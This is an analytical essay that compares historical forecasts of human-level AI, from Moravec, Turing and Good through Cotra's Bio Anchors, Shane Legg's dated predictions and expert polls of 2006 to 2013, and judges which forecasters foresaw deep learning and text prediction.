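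Like Bostrom, Moravec attributed AI's long disappointment to slow computers. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, blames shrinking budgets. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations after that, so cheaper computing only made up for the smaller budgets. Part of the thirty-year record of failure that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008 comes from this period. Training GPT-3 at 1 MIPS would take some three billion years.

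Robin Hanson, who commented on the paper in 1998, said it had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales. But he noted that researchers in chess, vision, speech and handwriting already expected speed to matter. Others had avoided those fields because they thought progress on their own problems was limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster machines would not help them. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers enormous machines overnight.

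Hanson's objection was a good one at the time, because nobody had shown that a program could turn more computing into general knowledge. Language models later gained such knowledge by training on text. They need both computing and text, so the distinction between problems limited by speed and problems limited by knowledge was less sharp than it looked.

None of this led Moravec to neural networks. He told Sandberg that control and learning methods "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much superior for robots, because the brain has to use slow components and a computer does not. He therefore rejected the second level, but he came close to part of the third. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, that would process large training sets and copy the results into vast numbers of cheaper machines. Developers now train language models in much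 the same way.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, states the general principle with two more decades of evidence. He argues that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have worked best by a large margin. He thinks researchers kept missing this because they worked as if their computers would never improve, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to make progress. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

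Moravec and Sutton draw slightly different conclusions from Deep Blue. Moravec uses it to measure how much computing a skill requires, while Sutton uses it as a case where deep search beat programs that tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton also cites speech recognition, vision and Go, and he names search and learning as two kinds of method that can use massive computation. A reader who had accepted his lesson in 1998 would have rejected Cyc's approach, but might well have expected search to produce advanced AI.

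### Equal computing, unequal ability

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects this whole family of forecasts. He sets out his case as an invented conversation with Moravec and the forecasters who came after him. In his view, the date of AGI depends on three things:

- H(t), the computing power available in year t
- K(t), how much researchers know by then about building minds
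- R(K), the computing power that somebody with that much knowledge would need

AGI becomes possible when H(t) ≥ R(K(t)), where H(t) is the computing power available at time t, K(t) is what researchers know by then about building AI, and R(K(t)) is the computing power AGI would require given that knowledge. Moravec could graph H, but nobody could graph K or R. The brain is one example of how much computing power is enough for a mind, but evolution produced it by a very different process from AI research.

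Studying the retina can't show how much computing power AGI would have required with the methods known in 1997, and the forecast depends on that amount. Suppose that from 1997 the computing power $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months, while better methods halve the amount required every two years. AGI would then arrive in about 2014 if the 1997 methods needed 100 million MIPS, and in about 2031 if they needed a million times as much.

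Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. He is right that matching one of the brain's inputs proves nothing by itself. But the comparison is unfair to Moravec in one respect, because he had records of vision and chess programs improving with more computing power, and nobody had a similar record for energy.

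Yudkowsky also argues that if equal computing power implied equal ability, supercomputers ought to match the agility and vision of spiders. In 1998 Moravec predicted small robot vacuum cleaners for the home by 2005, and the Roomba went on sale in 2002. He also predicted multipurpose "universal" robots, with a lizard's sense of space, by 2010, but nobody was selling them by then. The hardware for a lizard was available by Moravec's own reckoning, so on this point the record supports Yudkowsky.

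Several commenters replied that Yudkowsky had the history wrong. He says Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010. In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted a $10 million supercomputer with the brain's power before 2010 and a $1,000 version in 2030, under the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years". The commenters have the better evidence, because Moravec described his 1988 forecast in the same terms in 1998, long before anyone was arguing about it. Yudkowsky also says that supercomputers reached 10 trillion operations a second in 2008. Moravec noted in 2004 that several had already done so, though roboticists could not use them.

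Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, defended using computing power to forecast AI. He agreed that AI progress also depends on human effort and time. But he argued that forecasters should give computing the most attention, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few orders. He granted that AI was years behind Moravec's schedule and that the price of computing had fallen more slowly than Moravec and Kurzweil expected. But he said the AI boom was happening at about the scale of computing that Moravec had pointed to.

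A critic answered that a constant number of researchers can still produce a growing stock of ideas, so slow growth in effort does not mean slow growth in knowledge. Chess gives some support to both sides. One participant reported that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while hardware had improved far more than a thousandfold since 1995. By that measure, hardware mattered more than methods. But the 1995 program could not have matched 2015 programs on any realistic amount of hardware, so the new methods were also indispensable. Shulman's argument helps in estimating when advanced AI will arrive, but it is less help in choosing a paradigm, because R(K) falls when somebody finds the right method, and nobody can tell from the hardware graph which method that will be.

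### Bio Anchors and its missing factor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most elaborate forecast of this kind, usually called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, using several biological comparisons as guides. The lowest was the computing that one human brain does while growing up, and the highest was the computing done by all animal brains during evolution. She weighted these guesses, then asked when a developer could afford the result. Her model tracked "effective compute", which grows each year by

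g = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Her median date was around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that her forecasts of spending and of computing per dollar were fairly close, which was impressive because they implied the giant data centres that companies have since built. Her model didn't account for companies spending longer on each training run. Cotra's large error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the research group Epoch later put the figure at 200%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

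A simplified version of the model shows how much each error affected the forecast. The retrospective describes the gap between GPT-3 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a growth factor of g per year, closing that gap takes 12/log₁₀ g years.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year the gap closes, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth in both | 2.8 × 1.3 = 3.6 | 2042 |
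| Actual growth in computing, forecast growth in algorithms | 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7 | 2038 |
| Forecast growth in computing, actual growth in algorithms | 2.8 × 3.0 = 8.3 | 2033 |
| Actual growth in both | 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.7 | 2032 |

The full model is more complicated, and Cotra's own date was later than the one in the first row, but the pattern is similar. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, the estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

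Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecast. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can improve directly on a fixed benchmark but not on a system nobody has built. Even the 16-month figure would have implied progress of only about 70% a year, which was still far too low. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 network had become an easy task.

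The retrospective treats this as a good model with one bad number. It notes that AI has advanced since 2020 mainly through more computing power, much as Cotra expected, and that no new paradigm has made her units meaningless. It also credits Yudkowsky with arguing that her dates were too late. He reasoned that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce advanced AI, researchers would find something better first.

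One critic replied that a change of the kind Yudkowsky meant had already happened. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 seems to have used only two or three times as much computing power in training as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Someone else objected that letting models reason for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can only briefly replace growth in training. This was a significant change in how AI uses computing power, but the models were still large neural networks trained on text, so it affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive more than forecasts of which paradigm will produce it.

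Yudkowsky himself objected to the method. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalled adjusting Cotra's inputs at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition determines the answer. Kokotajlo said that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, and both claims could be true. The corrected date of 2030 is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive and the retrospective can only compare the date with what people expect in 2026.

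### What a reader in 2005 could have concluded

By 2005 a reader could have found estimates of the brain's computing power from 10 million to 10 billion MIPS, and doubling times for computing power from 12 to 24 months. Together these implied that brain-scale computing would become cheap sometime between 2013 and 2050. That range was too wide to plan around a single year, but it meant that a young researcher should expect such hardware within a working lifetime. The reader had no comparable way to estimate how long the software would take.

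Yudkowsky argues that only a few leading neural network researchers could have foreseen the move to gradient descent. He points out that in 2007 the best entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to get a better answer by using much more computing power on one model. This describes common practice well but understates what was known, since LeCun's digit-reading networks and Tesauro's backgammon program had both improved as they grew.

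A reader who took Moravec seriously could have asked what a thousand times more computing power would do for each route to advanced AI. That increase would take ten to twenty years if the trends of the time continued.

| Route | What a thousandfold increase in computing buys |
|---|---|
| Hand-entered knowledge, as in Cyc | Faster answers from the same facts |
| Exact Bayesian reasoning by listing every combination | About ten more yes-or-no facts |
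| Hutter's computable version of AIXI | Programs about ten bits longer |
| Search, as in chess | About four more half-moves of look-ahead |
| Evolved programs | A thousand times as many candidates |
| Brain emulation | A more detailed model, once somebody has scanned a brain |
| Neural networks | Larger networks and longer training, with fewer errors in the cases tested so far |

The first three routes gain very little. Approximate Bayesian methods do better than the exact version in the table, and four half-moves make a large difference in chess, so the comparison does not leave neural networks as the only candidate. But it does give networks an advantage that was absent from the arguments about logic and the brain. The reader would have had good grounds for the first level, and some grounds for believing less in hand-coded systems and more in networks, search and evolution. For the third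 level, the reader had Moravec's picture of factory computers working through large training sets. Moravec expected those machines to teach robots to see and move, and neither he nor Kurzweil gave any reason to think that the training set would be text.

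## Forecasters who named learning systems

Shane Legg extrapolated hardware trends much as Moravec did, but he also named the algorithms he expected the hardware to run. He reviewed his predictions on his blog each year, leaving a dated record of what he expected. He also knew the field well. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice for his thesis defence in Lugano, lists Hutter as his advisor and Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of a widely used neural network for sequences, as co-advisor. By late 2009 Legg was studying neuroscience at University College London under Peter Dayan, an expert on how brains learn from reward.

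### The forecast of December 2009

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. The mean of his distribution was 2028, because he put some probability on the 2030s, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He had been predicting 2025 for ten years. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

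His argument began with hardware: he plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and expected them to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. A PC with two good graphics cards could already do about 10¹³. He had read, probably in the 2009 paper by Raina and colleagues, that such cards trained large deep belief networks around 100 times as fast as ordinary processors.

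In the comments he explained why chips were moving in this direction. If a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency, running it ten times slower cuts its energy use a hundredfold. An engineer can then run 100 slow cores on the energy of one fast core and get ten times as much work done, provided the task splits into many small parts. Neural network training splits up well, so this was a good reason to expect new hardware to favour networks.

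Legg went too far in concluding that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. Training GPT-3 on his two-card PC would have taken about a thousand years.

His second source was neuroscience. He thought the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI, and that researchers already understood in outline how it learns from reward. The leading theory was temporal difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. In its general form, the error that the learner corrects is

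δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the total reward the learner expects from a situation onwards, r is the reward just received, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a monkey expects 0.2 units of juice and then hears a tone that always comes before 1 unit. With γ = 1, the error is 0 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, although the monkey hasn't drunk anything yet. Experiments in the 1990s found that dopamine cells in monkeys behave roughly like this. Once the animal has learned what the signal means, the cells fire at the signal, and they go quiet if the juice doesn't come.

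Wood reports that Legg had asked several researchers whether they would understand this system before 2020, and they typically said they would, well before then. Legg treated such findings as hints that shrink the space of possible designs "exponentially". If each hint halves the space, five hints leave 1/32 of it. But the space is so large that even this fraction is enormous, and the hints only rule out designs that differ from the brain, some of which might be easier to build.

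He was much less hopeful about the cortex, the part of the brain that handles most perception and abstract thought. He expected neuroscientists to be little help to AGI designers there for at least five years, because a wiring diagram explains little by itself and they had few ways to watch the cortex at work. He therefore turned to machine learning. He guessed that within ten years researchers would have "hierarchical temporal generative models", layered systems that learn how their input changes over time, good enough to fill the role of the cortex in an AGI. He named four kinds of work that might lead to them:

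- Deep belief networks.
- Temporal graphical models, which assign probabilities to sequences of events.
- Liquid computation, which sends signals through a fixed network of random connections and trains only the final step that reads them out.
- Slow feature analysis, which looks for properties that change slowly, such as which object is in view, while the individual pixels change quickly.

### Shulman's objection

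Carl Shulman, who later defended the use of computing power in AI forecasts, left the first comment under the post. He doubted that most people of similar ability and knowledge would assign 90% probability to the same 18-year period. If they would not, he wrote, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed with him.

Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI and hardware trends together, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted they were probably not representative. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who strongly disagreed with the estimates. Legg replied "Let's hope that he's right", and added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much in building AGI. He found the field shaky, "almost like philosophy", but said he had not had much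 exposure to it. He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

Tenenbaum was known for Bayesian models of how people learn from a few examples. Legg's preference for machine learning has held up well as a judgement about which method would produce advanced AI, but it was a poor answer to Shulman, who was asking about dates. Someone can be right about which method will succeed without having a good reason to expect it to succeed by 2036. Even a little deference to other views would have widened Legg's range of dates. If he put 5% on dates after 2036 and an equally informed sceptic put 60% on them, weighting the two views equally would give about 33%.

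He later widened the range. In 2011 an interviewer asked him by what years human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving if no disaster intervened, and he said 2018, 2028 and 2050. That left 10% for dates after 2050, whereas his 2009 range had left at most 10% for dates after 2036.

### The proto-AGI of 2011

On 31 December 2011 Legg repeated his forecast, now as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learned rather than programmed in, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

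By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. This single network could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg's predicted date was about two and a half years too early, but he was right that such a system would learn its abilities.

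| Legg's prediction | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest supercomputer reaches 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2019 or 2020 | 2009 | It did in 2022 |
| Desktop computers reach 10¹⁵ operations a second by the early 2020s | 2009 | The best gaming card of 2022 reached under a tenth of that in standard arithmetic, and over half of it at 8-bit precision |
| Researchers understand the brain's reward learning well before 2020 | 2009 | The outline survived, but basic details are still in dispute |
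| Deep belief networks or related models can fill the role of the cortex by 2019 | 2009 | Powerful layered models of sequences arrived, but from other methods |
| A learned proto-AGI appears by the end of 2019 | 2011 | One close to his description appeared in 2022 |
| AGI arrives, most likely in 2025 | 2009 | Still disputed |

None of the four methods Legg listed produced the leading systems, which are transformers trained by backpropagation, though his list ended in "etc." and so was not meant to be complete. His general description fits these systems better than his examples do. A language model has many layers, models sequences and can generate new ones. Developers now follow text prediction with training by trial and error, which resembles Legg's combination of a generative model with reinforcement learning.

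Legg clearly reached the first level of specificity, AI that mostly learns. He mostly reached the second, a neural network, although slow feature analysis and graphical models need not be neural networks. He deserves partial credit on the third, training end to end at very large scale. He expected huge computers and thought that groups with promising results would get access to them, but he imagined designers joining a substitute for the cortex to a separate reward system, as in the brain.

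Legg did not reach the fourth level, which was to name text prediction as the main training method. When asked in a 2011 interview what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years, he said that we would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceives and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind spent much of the following decade on games. In 2020 its Agent57 outscored a human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, but it had to learn each game separately. GPT-3, which was trained on text, attempted far more varied tasks that year.

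In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel points out that Legg's thesis suggested measuring intelligence by how well a system compresses text or fills in missing words. Legg replied that recent progress was "very aligned" with the thesis. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, adds search and a reward signal to an ideal sequence predictor, so anyone with an extremely good predictor has already solved much of the problem. This is a good theoretical reason to take text prediction seriously. But the thesis used text as a test of intelligence, and neither Legg's 2009 forecast nor his 2011 forecast mentioned text as the main source of training data.

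### Even odds by 2028

Legg has changed his dates very little since. In 2022 he said he had "always felt" that AGI had about a 50-50 chance of arriving by around 2030, according to *DeepMind* (2022), a collection of podcast excerpts. A year later he told Patel there was a 50% chance by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gave the same odds in a December 2025 interview and expected full AGI three to six years later.

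In Google DeepMind's interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can at least do the cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI would also match exceptional human feats, such as inventing a new theory in physics. To test for minimal AGI, he would give the system thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would rule it out. If it passed, a team with full access to its workings would spend a month or two looking for a typical human ability that it lacked.

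He thought the systems of late 2025 would still fail because they were bad at learning a new job over time and at some kinds of visual reasoning, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

Even a forecast held for 25 years should move later as time passes without AGI. If Legg's 2011 curve starts at the beginning of 2012, its median is around the end of 2026. Learning only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025 should have moved that median to about 2030. Legg still said 2028, so either recent progress was faster than he had expected, or "minimal AGI" is easier to reach than the "roughly human level" he first had in mind.

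### Turing and Good

Alan Turing argued for machines that learn in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He guessed that a program able to pass as human in a short typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate 60 programmers would need about 50 years to write the program, even if they discarded nothing. So he proposed building a machine like a child's mind, with little in it at first, and teaching it through rewards, punishments and instructions in language.

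Turing described trainable networks of randomly connected units in a 1948 report, but in 1950 he allowed that the child machine might start with a complete system of logic built in. He couldn't decide whether to begin with chess or with sense organs and English lessons, and recommended trying both. His reasoning fully supports the first level, but he did not choose between routes beyond that.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more specific in 1965. In the paper that introduced the "intelligence explosion", he expected the first machine more intelligent than any human to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He based this on the psychologist Donald Hebb's work, after whom Hebbian learning is named. His forecast reaches the second level and part of the third, 44 years before Legg's post.

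Good also thought that such a machine would more likely than not exist before 2000. Open Philanthropy (2016) places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that. Good's date was typical of his time, but his prediction about how the machine would be built has proved much more accurate.

### Schmidhuber, Hawkins, Hinton and Cannell

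Schmidhuber came close to the fourth level in an experiment before he wrote about the long-term future. In 1996 he and Stefan Heil trained a neural network to predict the next character of newspaper articles and used the predictions to compress them. The method produced smaller files than standard programs did, but it was about a thousand times slower. In a 2006 essay on the future of AI, he praised progress on recurrent networks and on mathematically optimal problem solvers such as AIXI. He also noted that the gaps between great events in history seemed to shrink towards zero around 2040, though he wondered whether this was an illusion caused by how people remember the past. He did not say that a general AI would come from predicting text.

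Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm, mainly to predict what the senses will deliver next. A large network that learns by predicting its input sounds modern. But Hawkins thought the neural networks of the time left out too much of the brain, and his company Numenta developed its own brain-based method, which never competed with deep learning on standard tests. Legg recommended the book to beginners but thought nothing in it was very original.

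Geoffrey Hinton did more than any of them to make neural networks work, but working on a method is different from predicting that it will lead to AGI. In 1986 he trained a network on three-part statements about the members of two families. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", it had to supply the third part, and it could usually do so for the few statements left out of its training. In 2012 his group said that bigger datasets and faster chips would improve its image classifier, which is a third-level forecast for vision. In an online question-and-answer session in November 2014, he said he would be disappointed if within five years no system could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. He gave no date for AGI in any of these texts.

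Jacob Cannell is the clearest example from LessWrong. In September 2010 he proposed raising human-like AIs inside a simulated world, where they would learn much as people do. In "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" (June 2015) he argued that the brain has few detailed inborn skills, and that large artificial networks could acquire similar abilities through similar general learning. That supports the third level, but the results from image recognition were widely known by then, so the claim deserves less credit than it would have in 2008. In 2022 he estimated a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He compared brains and artificial networks by the total computation used in learning, P = CT, where C is operations per step and T is the number of steps. By his estimates, GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ operations, and a human brain uses about 10²⁵ while growing up.

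| Forecaster | Text from | Expected route | Level reached | Date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A child machine that people educate | First | 2000, for a limited conversation test |
| Good | 1965 | Vast neural circuitry | Second, and part of the third | Probably before 2000 |
| Hawkins | 2004 | A brain-like predictor | First, and loosely the second | None |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | Recurrent networks or optimal problem solvers | Second, as one of two options | Perhaps around 2040 |
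| Legg | 2009 | A layered generative model with reward learning | Second, and part of the third | 2025 most likely |
| Hinton | 2012 | Large networks, for vision | Third, for vision | None |
| Cannell | 2015 | Large networks that learn as the brain does | Third | 75% by 2032 (in 2022) |

### Was everyone except Legg wrong?

Good, Schmidhuber and Hinton were right about the prospects of deep learning, contrary to the claim by some people on LessWrong that everyone except Legg was wrong about its prospects and timing. Moravec and Kurzweil gave dates in the same range as Legg's, and a commenter named Tim Tyler wrote under Legg's 2009 post that his own estimate from October 2008 agreed with it "to the year". Legg himself said that the few people he knew with his combination of interests gave similar dates.

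By 2009, only Legg among the forecasters discussed here had combined deep networks, reinforcement learning, graphics chips and a date in the 2020s in one forecast. That is impressive, but it is too early to know whether the date was right.

A reader in 2009 who chose among forecasters by expertise and confidence alone could easily have picked someone other than Legg. Three others were at least as well qualified and similarly optimistic about other routes. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran a large brain-simulation project in Switzerland, told an audience in Oxford that a human brain could be built within ten years. He knew more about the brain than Legg did, and in 2013 the European Union chose a project he led for funding of about a billion euros, but no such simulation existed by 2019. Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford professor, wrote in 1990 that he hoped Cyc would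 learn mainly by reading, starting in about the mid-1990s. Ben Goertzel, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had once employed Legg, was working on a designed hybrid, and in 2006 he gave a talk on how a "positive singularity" might be ten years away if people really tried.

A reader at the time would have done better to compare the reasons behind Markram's, Lenat's and Legg's forecasts. Markram needed far more data about the brain than anyone had, and Lenat needed people to keep typing in facts. Legg could point to learning methods that already ran much faster on cheap graphics cards. Legg's argument was sound in 2009 and explains a good part of what followed.

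Cannell's argument from neuroscience is harder to judge. He argues that deep learning amounts to reverse-engineering the brain, since several of its techniques came from neuroscience and the transformer's attention mechanism resembles a kind of short-term memory stored in changing connections between neurons. Critics reply that the transformer owes almost nothing to biology, and that researchers have abandoned most of DeepMind's brain-inspired designs. The critics have the stronger case about the transformer, because its inventors were trying to improve machine translation and were not guided by a resemblance noticed later. Neuroscience did give Legg a good reason to keep treating reinforcement learning as relevant to AGI when many people told him it wasn't.

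Legg later gave a better account of his reasons than the one he published in 2009. He told Patel that around 2001 he had taken from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* the idea that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. He expected both trends to favor algorithms that scale, and he expected developers in the 2020s to be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. The 2009 post covers computing at length but does not mention the growth of data, so it supports only half of this account.

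He was also less sure of the route to AGI than his predicted dates suggest. In another 2009 post, he criticised the Singularity Institute for betting on a single, highly constrained design. He wanted an organisation that would fund several promising AGI teams with different ideas, drop those that made no progress, and concentrate on safety once one of them began to succeed. That plan did not require knowing in advance which paradigm would win, but it depended on noticing the winner early enough to make it safe.

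## What surveys and publication counts show

When Legg published his forecast in 2009, Carl Shulman asked him why equally knowledgeable people disagreed with it. Most readers could not have judged Legg's neuroscience or hardware projections themselves, so they might sensibly have adopted the view of most experts. Polls from 2006, 2009 and 2012–13 give some idea of that view, although their organisers asked much more about when human-level AI would arrive than about how.

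### Polls of 2006 and 2009

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the workshop that launched AI as a field. The audience included every living participant of that workshop, along with graduate students and a few theorists. Müller and Bostrom (2016) published some of the audience's votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 123 people who voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 said more than 50 years, another 50 said never, and nine said within 25 years.

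The same audience was more hopeful about neuroscience. In another vote, 46% expected that within 50 years people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Only 19% had expected machines to simulate human intelligence in that time. The questions differ slightly and not everybody voted on both, but such a large gap suggests that the answers depended a good deal on the wording.

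Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, did ask about methods. They surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general AI in Washington in March 2009. The survey offered seven specific methods, ranging from neural networks and evolutionary learning to probability theory and a big store of hand-entered facts, and an eighth option that combined several methods. Of the seven specific methods, probability theory had the most supporters, but none of them had strong support from more than a few people. The academic paper on the survey, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that a majority preferred a combined design.

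With 21 respondents, two or three different attendees could have changed the ranking of the specific methods. Ben Goertzel, one of the surveyors, was building a combined design and had helped start the conference series, so people who shared his preference were probably more likely to attend. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* raises a similar concern about the predicted dates, because people who attend such conferences tend to be optimistic about general AI.

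The answers about money bear on the third level of specificity, end-to-end training at very large scale. Goertzel and his co-authors asked what difference $100 billion a year would make. Most respondents expected little benefit, and several thought it would slow research by drawing scholars into administration and the pursuit of money. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Some recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded 1980s attempt to build intelligent computers on a single paradigm, and recommended giving modest sums to many groups instead. That was sensible advice for a field short of ideas, and Legg wanted something similar. But anyone who expected a known method to succeed through scale alone would have had an obvious use for the money.

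### The poll of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in the largest poll of the period that asked about routes to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

| Group | When asked | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) |
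| Participants in two conferences on general AI in Oxford | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| All | | 170 of 549 (31%) |

Two-thirds of the responses therefore came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to run. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists three common faults in surveys of this kind: most respondents are not AI scientists, most are enthusiasts for human-level AI, or respondents were not chosen by an objective rule. It considers the most-cited group the only one free of all three.

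The first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated architectures (one design for many mental abilities) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
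| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI with a body) | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Other methods that at least one researcher knows | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory (the field behind AIXI) | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence (many simple agents acting together) | 13.6% |
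| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

These figures are the shares of respondents who ticked each option, not probabilities. They add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes. Someone who was 90% sure that neural networks would lead to HLMI would have ticked the same box as someone who thought networks might handle its vision. Many of the options are also compatible, since faster hardware helps almost any method. Müller and Bostrom called their list "an eclectic mix" and attached little importance to the particular options. They asked the question partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before giving dates.

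Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly. About 30 said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%. So at least 23 people must have contradicted themselves or skipped the question about dates.

At the Oxford conferences, 46% of respondents ticked whole brain emulation. That is about 33 people, or two-thirds of all its supporters. None of the 29 respondents from the most-cited group ticked it. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between groups, but a group of 29 is too small to reveal any but the largest. If 40% of them tick a box, the true share among similar researchers could easily be between 22% and 58%. The poll therefore can't show whether leading AI researchers thought better or worse of neural networks than philosophers did.

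The list had no box for machine learning in general, as one anonymous respondent complained in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of remarks from the poll. Another wrote that only "automatic learning" was promising, and that it would take many decades and methods unknown at the time to mature. Both comments support at least part of the first level, that AI will mostly learn, but neither is specific to neural networks. The 39.6% for networks probably understates how many respondents expected AI to learn.

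The useful figure for the third level would be the number of people who ticked all three of neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. If the three choices were unrelated, about 5% of respondents, or nine people, would have done so. The real number was probably higher, because people who believe in neural networks have more reason to want data and fast chips. But someone who ticked all three might still have expected a system of many separately designed parts. None of the options was close to the fourth level, training by text prediction.

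### The odd result for Bayesian nets

Bayesian nets came last, with 2.6%. This is surprising because probabilistic methods had produced some of the field's best results of the previous decade, and probability theory had been the most popular specific method at AGI-09. Probability theory covers much more than Bayesian nets, so the two results do not strictly conflict. A copy of the questionnaire dated 26 November 2012 includes Bayesian nets, so the option was available early on.

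Another reason for doubt is that 2.6% is the only percentage in the table that doesn't match a whole number of people out of 169, one fewer than the total number of responses. For example, 67 out of 169 is 39.6% and 7 is 4.1%, both of which appear in the table, but 4 is 2.4% and 5 is 3.0%. PT-AI also gives 2.6% on the poll's results page, so it is not just a printing error in the paper.

The 2.6% may be a misprint for 26.0%, which is 44 people out of 169 and would put Bayesian nets between evolutionary algorithms and logic. That is only a guess, and about one percentage in six would match a whole number of people by chance. Müller and Bostrom may instead have divided by a different number of people for this row. Either way, the 2.6% is too doubtful to show that experts had given up on Bayesian methods.

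### Papers and citations

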